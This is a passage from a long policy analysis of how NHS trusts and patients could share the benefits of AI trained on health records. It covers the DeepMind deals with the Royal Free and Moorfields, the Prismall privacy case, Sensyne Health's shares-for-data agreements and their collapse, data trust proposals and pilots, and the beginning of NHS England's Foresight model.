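| Publications | Studies of Streams in use | The 2018 study, and other research using the database |
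| Rights in a model | None, because Streams had no trained model | Use of DeepMind's model for non-commercial research |

The database was probably the greatest benefit Moorfields got from the agreement. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *DeepMind Updates* (2019) calls it one of the most advanced in eye research and says nine separate studies were already using it in 2018. It didn't depend on a trial or on Google's plans, and the hospital could keep using it after DeepMind lost interest.

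Moorfields also kept its staff, including Pearse Keane, the eye specialist who led the hospital's work with DeepMind. He later led the project in which researchers at Moorfields and University College London built RETFound, a model trained on NHS eye scans that can help detect eye disease and predict conditions such as heart attacks. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Moorfields launch AI model to boost global research into reducing blindness* says that any institution can use RETFound free of charge. Moorfields might have built the model anyway, but several years of working with DeepMind's engineers almost certainly helped.

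### Whether free software is fair payment

Free software is attractive to a hospital because it gets a tool it needs without finding the money, and the company supplies what it is good at. For Streams, the exchange may even have been generous to the Royal Free. The app wasn't built from patients' records, and most of the data was there so the hospital's own doctors could look at it. DeepMind got a hospital to test its product in and a better chance of selling it to others, but no valuable model. The trust's main failure was in how it treated its patients' privacy, and charging DeepMind more wouldn't have fixed that.

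The case for free software is weaker at Moorfields, where the scans and diagnoses made the model possible. Suppose an approved product would have cost £10 a scan, and the hospital had used it on 1,000 scans a day for 250 days a year. Free use would have saved £2.5 million a year, or £12.5 million over five years. If the product had a one-in-five chance of reaching clinics, the promise of free use was worth about £2.5 million when DeepMind made it. A hospital choosing between that promise and £3 million in cash should probably have taken the cash.

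These prices and odds are invented, but they illustrate a real risk to the hospital. The promise cost DeepMind almost nothing unless the product succeeded, and even then only the price that Moorfields would otherwise have paid. DeepMind risked its own money on engineers and computing, but unlike Moorfields, it could decide whether to carry on. Google may have had good reasons to stop even if the science worked, since approval is expensive and eye clinics are a small market for a company of its size.

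Moorfields couldn't easily bring a product to market itself either. It is allowed to use the trained model only for non-commercial research, so it has no right to license the weights to another company for commercial use. A better contract would have given the hospital commercial rights to the model if DeepMind hadn't applied for approval by a fixed date. DeepMind would have given up little, because it had chosen not to sell the product.

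Free use also makes a hospital dependent on the supplier. Once staff are used to a system, the hospital must either pay whatever the supplier asks when the free period ends or go through the disruption of replacing it. The Engineer reported that reviewers commissioned by DeepMind warned in 2018 that the company's position could give it "excessive monopoly power" over British health data. Instead, the Royal Free lost its supplier. A hospital that accepts software in return for data needs protection against both high prices and the loss of its supplier, such as a price cap after the free period and enough notice and technical help to switch to another system.

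The benefit also went only to Moorfields, the hospital that signed the agreement. Other NHS trusts would have had to buy the eye-scan system, although taxpayers across the country had paid for the scans used to train it. A free licence for the whole NHS would have been fairer to those taxpayers, but would have cost DeepMind much more.

### Why the patients' claim failed

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind for compensation on behalf of everyone whose records DeepMind had received. He used a representative action, in which one person claims for a group without each member having to join. He first claimed under data protection law but dropped that claim in January 2022, after the UK Supreme Court blocked a similar one in *Lloyd v Google*. He then sued for misuse of private information, for which courts can award damages when someone loses control of their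 information, even if the loss caused no distress.

A representative action requires everyone in the group to have the "same interest". The Royal Free's patients had very different records, so Prismall's lawyers asked only for the minimum that every patient could claim. The judge therefore had to consider the weakest case among 1.6 million people. She imagined a patient who went to the hospital once, gave a name and part of an address, and left without seeing a doctor. The patient had no embarrassing condition and had already mentioned the visit on social media. In her example, DeepMind stored the record securely for up to a year, and nobody looked at it.

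The judge decided that this patient had no realistic prospect of proving a reasonable expectation of privacy, or of winning more than token damages. The whole claim therefore failed in May 2023, before trial. The Linklaters audit had found an average of more than 100 messages per patient, and the judge accepted that some people's records were far more detailed. But the claim couldn't rely on their stronger cases, because the group would then no longer have shared the same interest.

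The Court of Appeal's *Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another* (2024) upheld the decision that December. Panopticon's *Prismall in the Court of Appeal* (2024) explains that the main reason was that some patients had made their own information public. Google and DeepMind had cited patients who gave press interviews about their treatment. The judges found it distasteful to use these patients' generosity against them, but they accepted the argument. Excluding such people from the group wasn't practical, because nobody knew who most of its members were or what they had posted. The court said such a claim is "always going to be very difficult to bring", in a passage quoted by 11KBW (2024), the chambers of Prismall's barristers.

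According to *Representative actions for mis-use of private information* (Evans, 2024), a claim that includes people's individual circumstances is too varied to bring for a group, and one that leaves them out may be too weak to succeed. The approach is logical, but it has the odd result that a company that takes millions of varied records is safer from this kind of claim than one that takes a few thousand records from a single HIV clinic, where every patient's information is sensitive.

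Prismall's lawyers also complained that DeepMind used the records to develop its general abilities and improve its commercial prospects, an argument that comes close to a demand for benefit sharing. The High Court judge held that this wasn't a separate misuse of information, though a company's purpose could affect whether patients had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Even if Prismall had won, patients would have received compensation for lost privacy, not a share of DeepMind's gains.

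Patients can still sue individually, and those with detailed or sensitive records might win. In City AM's *Court rejects appeal in data privacy class action against Google*, Kate Scott, a lawyer at Clifford Chance, doubted that the damages would justify the effort. Patients can also sue as a group if each one signs up, but that brings in fewer people, which makes it less attractive to the investors who fund such cases. At a hypothetical £100 each, damages for all 1.6 million patients would have totalled £160 million. If 5,000 signed up, the total would be £500,000, which the legal costs could easily exceed.

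Competition law may offer another route. In a case worth about £3 billion, Liza Lovdahl Gormsen argues that Meta abused its dominance by making Facebook users hand over data about their activity elsewhere, and that it would otherwise have paid them for it. Fountain Court's *The Court of Appeal rejects Meta's attempt to exclude the remedy of user damages from competition law* (2026) reports that Meta failed to have this kind of payment ruled out, although the court hasn't decided that Meta owes anything. The claim is closer to benefit sharing than Prismall's was, because it depends on what the data would have cost in a fair deal. Patients would struggle to bring a similar claim, since they would have to show that the company dominated a market and abused that position. DeepMind had no such power over the Royal Free in 2015, when the trust had approached the company.

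## Sensyne Health: company shares in exchange for patient data

Moorfields could benefit from free software only if DeepMind finished it. Sensyne Health, a British AI company, instead offered NHS trusts shares in itself, which could pay off even if any one product failed. Thirteen trusts signed up. The company nearly ran out of money in 2022, and the shares held by two of the trusts alone lost about £14.5 million in value. There is no public sign that any trust ever received a royalty.

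### The terms of a strategic research agreement

Sensyne called its contracts with hospitals strategic research agreements. Cambridge University Hospitals signed one for five years in December 2021. The trust would give Sensyne non-exclusive access to its three million de-identified records in return for Sensyne shares, yearly funding for the trust's data systems and a royalty.

The agreement promised the trust 4,285,714 new shares, or 2.6% of the company. At 175p each, the price Sensyne had used in earlier agreements, they were worth £7.5 million, but the market price was already lower. The 1,428,571 shares that Great Ormond Street Hospital agreed to take that September were worth £2.5 million at 175p but only about £2 million at the market price.

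A British public company that pays for something with new shares must first get an independent valuation of what it is buying. Sensyne Health (2022) disclosed at the end of January that it still didn't have this valuation for Cambridge or four other trusts, so it hadn't issued their shares. Its access to all of their records depended on issuing the shares, which sensibly protected the trusts.

The funding was worth up to £350,000 a year, or £1.75 million over five years. The trust could spend it only on technology for preparing and analysing the records. Sensyne would benefit from that work too, but the trust would still have better data systems if the company failed.

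The royalty was a share of Sensyne's revenue from research under the agreement. Cambridge's announcement gives no rate, but Sensyne Health (2019) promised its partner trusts 4% of the revenue from a £5 million contract with the drug company Bayer. That comes to £200,000, or £40,000 for each of the five trusts that Digital Health had listed as partners that year, if they shared it equally. The royalty covered revenue "generated by Sensyne", so if Sensyne sold an algorithm to another company, the new owner's later sales arguably wouldn't count.

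Finally, a lock-up barred the trust from selling any shares for two years after receiving them. Lock-ups reassure other investors that a large holder won't suddenly sell and push the price down, but they also stop the holder from selling in response to bad news. According to Sensyne Health's *Financial results for the 12 months ended 30 April 2021* (2021), two American hospital groups, St Luke's and Sentara, accepted restrictions lasting only 12 months.

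If Cambridge had received its shares in January 2022, it couldn't have sold them until January 2024. The whole stake would have been worth about £131,000 at 3.05p a share, the price around midday on 8 April 2022. That is less than five months of funding at the maximum yearly rate.

### From flotation to delisting

Paul Drayson, a member of the House of Lords and former science minister, floated Sensyne on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, in August 2018, raising £60 million at a valuation of £225 million. Drayson described the company as a "docking station" between hospitals and drug companies. It would analyse patient records for drug companies' projects without handing over the records.

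Sensyne's revenue never came close to covering its costs. In its best year, which ended in April 2021, it had revenue of £9.1 million and an operating loss of £27.9 million. More than half of the revenue came from software that read COVID-19 tests, while projects for drug and biotechnology companies brought in £3.6 million. Investors were still optimistic, valuing the company at more than £285 million that April.

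In October 2021 Sensyne warned of a "material uncertainty" about whether it could stay in business. It put itself up for sale in November, a month before Cambridge signed. By mid-January it had £2.8 million in the bank and its shares had fallen to 20.6p, Digital Health reported. Its broker and some existing investors then lent it £6.35 million, and Sensyne agreed to repay 1.25 times that amount.

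On 8 April 2022 the company announced a £15 million rescue. The lenders would get convertible notes, loans that can turn into new shares. Existing shareholders would then own a smaller part of the company. If the new shares made up 90% of the total, for example, a 2.6% stake would shrink to 0.26%. The share price fell by as much as 89% that day, according to Bloomberg's *U.K. Labour Peer's Data Firm Drops 89% on Shareholder Wipeout* (2022), and the company's value dropped to about £5 million.

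Drayson resigned, and his replacement, Alex Snow, told staff that up to 80 of their 124 jobs were at risk, as City A.M.'s *Medical tech firm Sensyne set to axe 80 staff* reported. The company left the stock market in May. Sensyne's successor company, Arcturis, still works with NHS hospitals. Oxford University Hospitals began a three-year cancer data programme with Arcturis in 2024, and hospitals in London, Leeds and Berkshire signed agreements in 2025.

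### What the trusts received

Most of the figures below come from Sensyne's results and from *Sensyne Health was delisted from AIM* (2022), which reproduces reporting by The Register. NHS trusts close their accounts on 31 March, so the amounts left at Oxford and at Chelsea and Westminster don't reflect the crash on 8 April.

| Trust | Shares promised | What its accounts or statements showed |
|---|---|---|
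| Oxford University Hospitals | About £5 million | £9.2 million written off, about £0.6 million left |
| Chelsea and Westminster | About £5 million | Down by about £5.4 million, £387,000 left |
| Great Ormond Street | About £2 million, and up to as many shares again for research milestones | Unable to value its shares after the delisting |
| Somerset | £2.5 million at 175p | Shares still held, with no available valuation |
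| Royal Wolverhampton | £1.7 million | Accounts not yet out in August 2022 |
| Milton Keynes | £1.3 million | Accounts not yet out in August 2022 |
| Cambridge | £7.5 million at 175p | No sign that Sensyne ever issued the shares |
| George Eliot and Wye Valley | £2.5 million at 175p | Shares still not issued in January 2022, three years after the deal |

Oxford's loss partly reversed an earlier gain. Oxford University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Statutory Accounts for the Year Ended 31 March 2022* (2022) show a £7.3 million rise in the value of its investments the year before, apparently on the same shares. The holding seems to have gone from about £2.5 million to £9.8 million and then to £0.6 million within two years. The trust had received the shares in exchange for data, so it didn't lose money it had set aside for patients, and the £9.2 million fall was less than 1% of its yearly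 income. But it missed the chance to sell for nearly £10 million in 2021, if its own agreement allowed that.

Cambridge told The Register that it hadn't shared any data with Sensyne, although its agreement covered three million records. The trust apparently received no shares either, a lucky result of signing so late. Somerset also seems to have supplied no data by August 2022, though The Register's wording could refer to Great Ormond Street instead.

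In its results, Sensyne mentions the trusts' 4% of the Bayer revenue only as a future payment. Even if it had paid 4% of all its £3.6 million from drug and biotechnology companies in its best year, the trusts would have shared £144,000. The funding for data systems was more dependable. Sensyne spent £1.0 million on trusts' technology in the year to April 2021. Great Ormond Street, which signed its agreement in September 2021, said in 2022 that Sensyne's funding was helping it to develop its data infrastructure.

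### Whether the records were anonymous

In January 2022 Sensyne said its agreements gave it access to 12.9 million anonymised UK patient records, including three million from Cambridge. It didn't hold copies of all of them, and its main analysis platform contained about 1.1 million patients' records at the end of 2021.

medConfidential (2022), the campaign group, wrote to the trusts that April to argue that the data they had sent was only pseudonymised. In pseudonymised data, a code replaces each patient's name, so that records about the same person can still be linked. The group argued that this made it personal data in law, whatever the contracts called it. Patients would then have rights over it, including a right to object, and the trusts could face claims and fines.

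Sensyne and the trusts maintained that the data was anonymous. Somerset told Tech Monitor that its data protection officer and the senior officer responsible for patient information reviewed each request. If they approved it, the trust's analysts extracted the records, anonymised them and sent them encrypted to Sensyne. Sensyne then applied further anonymising techniques before analysing them.

The campaigners' argument is strongest for detailed histories, since a few dates and diagnoses can single out a patient even without a name. Cambridge's announcement described its records as "longitudinal", meaning that they follow each patient over time. But linking two records to the same patient doesn't necessarily reveal who the patient is, and whether patients can be identified may differ from one trust to another.

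medConfidential considered going to court, and a €12,000 grant paid for research into a possible case. Digital Freedom Fund's *Exploitation of sensitive personal medical data by commercial entities* lists that research as complete. No court or regulator seems to have decided who was right.

### What happened to the data

medConfidential urged the trusts to end their agreements and make Sensyne delete their data. It believed that the contracts allowed this after a serious breach or a change of control, though not all of them were public. Monika Sobiecki, a lawyer at Bindmans who advised the group, told Tech Monitor that Sensyne might sell the data to a company inclined to re-identify patients if its financial difficulties continued. Sensyne's policy was that nobody should sell patient data or share it directly with drug companies, and there is no evidence that it broke this policy. But new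 owners can change a company's policy, so a hospital is safer with a contractual right to deletion.

HSJ's *Trusts left with valueless company shares given in exchange for patient data* reports that several trusts reviewed their agreements. Nobody appears to have published a list of the trusts that left or confirmed which data Sensyne deleted. Arcturis now describes its hospital network as a research database with approval from the Health Research Authority, the national body that oversees research ethics. This gives patients some assurance about the current network but doesn't show what happened to the older data.

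Deleting the data wouldn't have affected any models Sensyne had already trained. It had developed SYNE-COV with Chelsea and Westminster, a machine learning algorithm that predicted risk in patients with COVID-19 and had regulatory approval in the UK. In its letter, medConfidential asked for the deletion of data but didn't mention algorithms. A trust that wants to keep using such a model if its developer fails needs a copy of the weights and a licence from the start. A clause that hands over the weights only on insolvency is riskier, because an English court might refuse to enforce it if that would disadvantage other creditors.

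### Problems with Sensyne and problems with shares

Some of Sensyne's troubles were its own fault. Four months after the flotation, it gave bonuses of £850,000 to Drayson and £200,000 to its finance chief, neither of which it had disclosed in its listing documents, according to City A.M.'s *Peer-backed technology firm Sensyne Health plots FTSE departure as financial issues escalate*. The stock exchange publicly censured the company and fined it £406,000. A later dispute with the finance chief cost £1.1 million. Sensyne also depended on a few large contracts, and in January 2022 it wrote off about £4 million that a customer owed. Company sources blamed poor NHS computer systems for the slow flow of data. Slow data would have hampered a better-run company too.

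Even good management would have left each trust with a concentrated risk. Professional investors in start-ups spread their money over many companies, whereas each trust had a stake in one that was losing money. The trust's yearly funding and royalty depended on the same company, so they were at risk along with its shares.

The trusts had little control either. Together they owned at most 16.2% of Sensyne, counting shares it hadn't issued, while Drayson and his wife held 22.8%. Trust executives sat on an NHS Partnership Board, which didn't run the company. Leaving AIM normally requires 75% of the votes cast, so the trusts could have blocked the delisting only with allies or on a low turnout. Blocking it would probably have bankrupted the company, which had said it was unlikely to survive the month without the new loan.

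Owning shares also gave the trusts a conflict of interest, because they had to protect their patients' records while holding an investment that depended on Sensyne's access to those records. In April 2022, withdrawing the data would have hurt the company and reduced any value their shares still had. The conflict was greatest at Great Ormond Street, which could earn up to 1,428,570 more shares as research projects reached their milestones. If the hospital refused to approve a project on privacy grounds, it might miss out on some of those shares. The sums were small for a large hospital. There is no evidence that any trust put its investment before its patients, but patients could not easily check whether one had.

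### The case for taking shares

Despite what happened at Sensyne, shares have an advantage over royalties when a company trains models. A royalty applies only to the revenue named in the contract, and the company can argue that its latest model depends little on the hospital's data. A shareholder benefits from all of the company's products, and from a sale of the company, without having to trace those gains back to patient records.

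Shares also suit young companies with little cash. A start-up that could not pay a hospital £2.5 million might willingly give it shares worth that much. In March 2021, Oxford's holding was worth almost twice its original value, so accepting shares could have been profitable. Drayson also argued that a fair return to the NHS helps to maintain public support for research on patients' records. A YouGov survey commissioned by Sensyne found that the public and members of Parliament supported such research if it had proper controls and the NHS received a fair financial return.

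Early investors expect most of their companies to fail and rely on a few large successes. Suppose ten start-ups each give the NHS £2.5 million in shares. Nine fail, and the tenth grows twentyfold in value. The NHS's shares are then worth £50 million, twice their original value. But if ten trusts each hold shares in a different start-up, nine of them end up with nothing.

A national fund holding all ten stakes would spread the risk, and it could keep investment decisions away from the people who approve access to records. It would still own part of companies that sell to the NHS, so it would need to stay out of purchasing decisions. Trusts negotiated with Sensyne individually, before England's national guidance on such deals was published. A trust negotiating alone and without such guidance would do better to ask for enough cash to cover its costs and the value of its data, and to treat any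 shares as a bonus that it can sell early.

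## Data trusts: from proposal to pilots

The hospitals that dealt with DeepMind and Sensyne negotiated separately, and their patients took no part. A data trust would put independent trustees in charge of data, or of people's rights over data, and require them to act for a defined group. (An NHS trust is a public body that runs hospitals, not a trust in this sense.) The British government began paying for experiments with data trusts in 2018. The pilot on NHS records, in 2022, was a study of what patients wanted and never became a working trust.

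### Two meanings of the term

The computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti recommended data trusts in a 2017 review for the UK government on how to expand the country's AI industry. They meant a set of standard terms and procedures for sharing data between organisations that hold it and companies that want it for AI. A hospital and a start-up could adapt a tested agreement instead of paying lawyers to write one from scratch. The people described in the data wouldn't necessarily have a say.

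In 2018 the UK government promised that the Office for Artificial Intelligence, the AI Council and a planned centre for data ethics would work together to create data trusts. A parliamentary committee had urged the government to use the trusts to get more value from NHS and other public datasets, according to Tech Monitor.

In 2019, Delacroix and Lawrence, a law professor and a machine learning researcher, proposed a different version in *Bottom-up data Trusts*. Individuals would pool their legal rights over their data and appoint trustees to exercise them. For example, 200,000 people with diabetes could form a trust, and a company that wanted to train a model on their records would have to negotiate with its trustees. People could choose among many trusts. One might give academic researchers free access while another tried to earn as much as possible, and members could switch between them.

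The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that promotes wider use of data, had found people using the term "data trust" in conflicting ways. In October 2018 it adopted a working definition, "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data" (Hardinges, 2020, *Data trusts in 2020*). This is broad enough to cover a contract between companies as well as a patients' trust. The ODI also states that its data trusts "are not legal trusts", although they borrow from legal trusts.

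### What trustees owe their members

In a legal trust, one person (the settlor) places something of value under the control of a trustee, who must manage it for a beneficiary. In Delacroix and Lawrence's version, patients would usually be both settlors and beneficiaries. Trustees would owe the beneficiaries a fiduciary duty of undivided loyalty, whereas an ordinary duty of care only requires reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. A trustee can receive a salary but can't otherwise profit from the position or let another interest compete with the beneficiaries' interests. If beneficiaries sue, the trustees have to show that they acted properly, and a court can enforce the trust.

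This rules out an AI company as trustee of the data it uses, because the company also has to serve its shareholders. Delacroix and Lawrence make this objection to the American legal scholar Jack Balkin's proposal to give online companies fiduciary duties to their users. The NHS trusts that held Sensyne shares had a similar conflict.

How hard trustees should bargain depends on the trust's terms and purpose as well as their duty of loyalty. Trustees told to maximise income should press for a royalty, but those running a trust for medical research could reasonably let a university train a model for free.

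### Which rights a patient can hand over

Lawyers disagreed about whether a trust could hold data. A legal report for the ODI concluded that data isn't property and so can't be held in trust. Mills & Reeve's *Structure of a data trust* lists as a second difficulty that trustees must act in the beneficiaries' best interests. That is awkward for a framework meant to serve companies as well as patients.

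Delacroix and Lawrence answer the first objection by pointing out that trusts hold rights. A trustee who holds a bank account, for example, has a right to be paid by the bank, and rights over data could be held in the same way. The argument is convincing as legal theory, but it means that a trust is only as strong as the rights its members bring to it. The main ones come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law that Britain kept in amended form after leaving the EU.

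| Right | What trustees could use it for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Getting a copy of a member's data | The holder can take a month and choose the format |
| Portability | Moving data to an approved user in a form computers can read | Covers only data the person provided, and only if the holder relies on consent or a contract |
| Erasure | Withdrawing data from a holder that breaks the trust's terms | Doesn't apply if deletion would seriously impair research |
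| Objection | Stopping a particular use | Research for a public-interest task can override it |

NHS bodies generally process care records under their public duties rather than by consent, so the portability right rarely applies to those records. A patient can get a copy of a hospital record but can't make the hospital send it to a data trust in a form suitable for training.

Patients would also need to transfer these rights to the trustees. Delacroix and Lawrence found that the GDPR lets people appoint a non-profit body to complain or go to court for them, but the provision doesn't mention access, portability or erasure. They argued that national parliaments could fill the gap without breaching EU law. In Britain a solicitor can already request a client's records, but only on that client's instructions. A trustee would need authority to decide for thousands of people at once.

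These rights weaken as data moves further from what a person supplied. They are strongest for information someone typed into a form and weakest for conclusions a company drew, such as a credit score. A trained model's weights are further removed still, so trustees would have to negotiate any share of the model's revenue before training began, as hospitals would.

### The Open Data Institute's three pilots

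The Open Data Institute ran three government-funded pilots from December 2018 to March 2019, none of which involved health records. One worked with WILDLABS, a conservation technology network, on sharing pictures and sound recordings that could help detect illegal wildlife trade. Another covered food waste. The third, in the London borough of Greenwich, covered parking spaces, charging points for electric cars and energy use in social housing.

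The ODI reported "huge demand" for data trusts and concluded that they could help where the parties had conflicting interests. In the wildlife pilot, for example, academics had collected data for research, while developers wanted it to build tools. The ODI found that no single design would suit every case. Pinsent Masons, a law firm that worked on two of the pilots, reported that the ODI considered UK trust law "inappropriate" for the purpose. The ODI wanted further work on company structures, template agreements and business models. UKAuthority's *ODI says data trust pilots highlight potential* noted that the effort needed to build and run a trust was hard to estimate.

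Four months was long enough to ask organisations what they wanted, but too short to find out whether trustees could refuse a powerful company or cover their own costs. The interest organisations expressed is also limited evidence of demand, because it didn't commit them to providing data or money. When the pilots ended, WILDLABS was looking for funds to set up a real trust, and the ODI's chief executive, Jeni Tennison, called for funding for a next phase with more pilots.

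The Open Data Institute (ODI) then broadened its work to "data institutions", which also include data clubs and cooperatives. Its *Increase access to data while maintaining trust* acknowledges many uncertainties about how such institutions could last. In October 2024 the ODI took charge of Solid, a project started by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, that lets people keep their data in personal online stores. Solid could give patients more control over who sees their data, but they would still need someone to negotiate for them.

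### Sidewalk Labs in Toronto

Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned to build a neighbourhood full of sensors on Toronto's waterfront. In 2018 it proposed a "Civic Data Trust" to calm fears about privacy, according to Oxford Law Blogs. An independent body would decide who could collect data in the area's public spaces and how they could use it.

Sidewalk was proposing the body that would regulate it, and people walking down the street could not have chosen which trust governed their data. That October the privacy expert Ann Cavoukian resigned as an adviser because Sidewalk couldn't guarantee that other companies would remove identifying details as they collected data. A year later Waterfront Toronto, the public agency in charge of the site, got Sidewalk to drop the trust and leave control of the data to existing laws and public bodies. The agency could insist because Sidewalk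 needed its approval to build.

Sidewalk abandoned the project in May 2020, blaming economic uncertainty, and Google absorbed the company at the end of 2021. Nobody ever tested the trust. The public agency controlled something Sidewalk needed, which gave it more power over the company than the proposed trustees would have had.

### The 2021 plan for GP records

England's general practices, the local surgeries where most people first see a doctor, hold some of the health service's most useful records. These records cover almost the whole population and list nearly every prescription, test and referral. Ben Goldacre, an Oxford professor who reviewed health data for the government, called them "the jewel in the crown of NHS data".

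On 12 May 2021 NHS Digital, then the national body for health data, told GP surgeries that it would collect their patients' records in a new system called General Practice Data for Planning and Research. It would replace direct identifiers with codes and treat patients as having agreed unless they opted out within about six weeks.

More than a million people opted out within a month, according to *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* (Redhead, Bowden and colleagues, 2025). That was only about 2% of registered patients, but NHS Digital postponed the collection, then paused it indefinitely and promised to redesign it completely. Officials, campaigners, patient groups and companies were still discussing the plan in summer 2022 at a private roundtable, summarised in *General Practice Data for Planning and Research* (Freeguard and Shepley, 2023). Redhead and colleagues saw little sign of progress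 on the redesign by late 2024.

The delay has been credited to patients' collective power. Doctors probably helped too, since some GPs advised all their patients to opt out, and each surgery is legally responsible for its own records. The episode is still the best evidence that patients can influence a national data plan. But patients could only refuse, because nobody had authority to negotiate for the million people who opted out. There was also no central list of them, so nobody could go back to them with a better offer.

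### The General Practice Data Trust

The Data Trusts Initiative, which set out to put Delacroix and Lawrence's idea into practice, announced its first pilots in 2022. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care* (2023) describes one in Brixham, a fishing town in Devon, that aimed to give residents more say over their data. Another, Born in Scotland, was building a system to look after data from a study of newborn children. The third was the General Practice Data Trust, which a team at the University of Manchester ran from April to December 2022.

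The Manchester researchers wanted to know why people had opted out and whether a trust would change their minds. They surveyed 184 patients and 86 GPs, interviewed 18 people and spoke to 22 people across two focus groups. Most GPs were too busy for an interview, so the published findings mainly reflect patients' views. The focus group participants were recruited through a patient charity's newsletter, and at least ten had a professional or voluntary role connected with health or care. The study therefore represents the opinions of engaged patients better than those of the general public.

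Participants generally supported medical research but distrusted companies that would profit from their records. One compared the 2021 plan to "a thief coming into the house". Another said that if drug companies were making large sums from the data, the NHS should have its share. Many liked the idea of a trust with patients on its board, although some feared that the board would be compliant or that the trust would be one more isolated organisation.

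They also wanted continuing control. The Patient Information Forum reports that this could mean choosing which types of organisation to share with, or deciding case by case. Deciding case by case would weaken a trust's bargaining position, because its trustees couldn't promise a company any particular set of records. Choosing between types of organisation would be much easier to combine with a collective deal.

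Redhead and colleagues propose setting up the trust as a charity. Patients, GPs and others could join as voting members and help choose the trustees. Committees would approve researchers and set fees, charging companies more than universities. The fees would pay for maintaining the data. Contracts could require researchers to publish their findings and might give the NHS a licence to use resulting inventions. Most of this is realistic, because UK Biobank already works as a charity that charges for access. Elected trustees would give patients more influence than UK Biobank's volunteers have.

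But a charity would serve a different group from the trust that Delacroix and Lawrence imagined. It would benefit the whole public, including people who had refused to share their records, and it couldn't pay profits to its members. That fits many participants' wish to give something back to the NHS. It also means trustees could accept a low price if they thought faster research would do the public more good.

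The researchers suspect that the Charity Commission, which regulates English charities, lacks the resources to oversee something so large. NHS England could do it, but the 2021 plan had damaged public trust in the organisation. In their 2025 article, the researchers still called for practical trials.

### A health data cooperative in Switzerland

A cooperative can give people similar control without trust law. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) treats trusts, cooperatives and contracts as alternatives for groups that have first agreed on a purpose. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Bern University of Applied Sciences helped found MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative, in 2015.

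Anyone can open a MIDATA account, store copies of their health data there and decide which studies may use it. Account holders can also join the cooperative and vote on how it is run. In one project, thousands of people with pollen allergies recorded their symptoms in an app. Other projects have followed patients with multiple sclerosis and people recovering from obesity surgery. MIDATA does not pay members for their data. Its business model is to earn money from services to research projects and put any surplus back into the platform and research.

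MIDATA has people gather the data themselves, which avoids the difficulty of getting records from hospitals. This works well for a study of hay fever, but building anything like the archive behind Epic's Comet model this way would take far longer, and a company that wants hospital histories can approach the hospitals directly.

### Why few trusts opened

In 2021, a survey for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, found that 80% of projects were under five years old or not yet operating (GPAI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit*).

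A trust has to pay for lawyers, security and insurance before it earns anything. The ODI's pilots had four months of funding and the General Practice Data Trust had nine. Zable and Verhulst describe a wider "who pays?" problem in 2026, as open-data services become more expensive to run and some of their funders withdraw.

Trusts also have trouble getting started. A company has little reason to negotiate with a trust with only 500 members, and patients have little reason to join until companies negotiate. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest enrolling people in a publicly funded trust by default, rather like a workplace pension, with reminders that they can leave or switch. They admit that this is paternalistic. Default enrolment would also assume that people agreed, which is the feature of the 2021 plan that caused so much anger.

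Record holders have no duty to cooperate with a data trust. England has more than 6,000 general practices, and each would have to decide whether to work with a GP data trust. If the trust signed up ten a week, it would need over 11 years to include them all. Hospitals could prefer to keep making their own deals.

### Bargaining when the state can authorise access

A trust's bargaining power depends on how much worse a company's model would be without its members' records. Suppose that each doubling of the number of records makes a model worth $v$ more. If there are $N$ records and the trust can withhold $m$ of them, the most a company should pay is

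$$v \log_2 \frac{N}{N-m}$$

If a model were trained on 60 million patients' records and $v$ were £10 million, a trust with a million members could ask for at most about £240,000, or 24p per member, which would barely pay for a small office. A trust with 30 million members could ask for £10 million. The figures are invented, but they show why a trust covering a small and fairly typical part of the population would struggle to get a good price.

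Even these sums depend on the trust being able to withhold the records. NHS Digital notified surgeries of the 2021 collection under a law that lets it require them to supply data, so it could have obtained the records even if a trust had agreements with every GP in England. The European Health Data Space will let public bodies in the EU approve access without asking each patient, although patients can opt out. A company that can get a permit from the state does not need a deal with trustees.

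The trust's remaining leverage would be the opt-out. It could ask its members to opt out together, then tell the government what terms would bring them back, which the million people who opted out in 2021 couldn't do. That might work politically even if losing their records made little difference to a model. But England's national opt-out doesn't cover anonymised data. A long boycott would also make health research less reliable, especially if some groups joined it more than others, and the trustees of a medical charity would find that hard to justify.

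Opting out wouldn't stop a company from using a model on the trust's members, either. Zable and Verhulst describe a navigation app in Taiwan that showed accurate countdowns for red lights, although the government had never released the timings. The company had worked them out from vehicle movements. Similarly, a model trained on other people's records can predict a member's risk of stroke.

One objection to giving trustees more power is that an elected government has a better claim to speak for 60 million patients than a board chosen by the few who care enough to vote. Delacroix and Lawrence themselves accept that the law may have to require every trust to share some kinds of health data for the public good. But a government that wants to attract AI companies may be tempted to charge them too little, and patients cannot vote separately on the price.

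The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* proposes a National Data Trust, owned mostly by the government and the NHS, that would connect NHS records and attract investment from companies. It would have the access to records that independent trusts lack, but its managers would have to consider investors as well as patients, so it wouldn't meet Delacroix and Lawrence's test of undivided loyalty. A better compromise would be for Parliament to give independent trustees, some elected by patients, the power to set minimum terms for commercial AI training on public records. The government would have to fund the trustees and accept that they might turn down a deal it wanted.

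Without such a law, a trust has the best chance of securing benefits if its members have a rare disease. If 4,000 of a country's 5,000 patients joined, a company without their records would have at most 1,000 patients' records from that country, a loss of more than two doublings of data. In the example of a million typical patients, the loss was about a fortieth of a doubling. The trust could reasonably ask for free or cheap access to any resulting test or treatment. The company might still find patients abroad, and members who urgently need a treatment may not want their trustees to withhold the records for long.

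## Foresight: a model trained on the records of England's population

A data trust would have needed thousands of GP surgeries to cooperate, but NHS England, which runs the English health service, already had a copy of most patients' GP records because it had collected them for Covid-19 research. From 2023, university researchers used these records to train Foresight, a model that predicts future illness. No company owned Foresight, and NHS England kept both the records and the model's weights, so the public didn't have to negotiate for a share of the benefits. But NHS England paused the project in 2025 after doctors' organisations objected to the use of records collected for Covid-19 research, and in late 2026 patients had still received nothing from it.

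### What the researchers built

The researchers came from University College London and King's College London. An earlier version of Foresight was trained on data from about 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital. The team trained the national version inside NHS England's secure data environment (SDE) on eight linked datasets, including GP records, hospital admissions and vaccinations. The data cover November 2018 to December 2023, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*.

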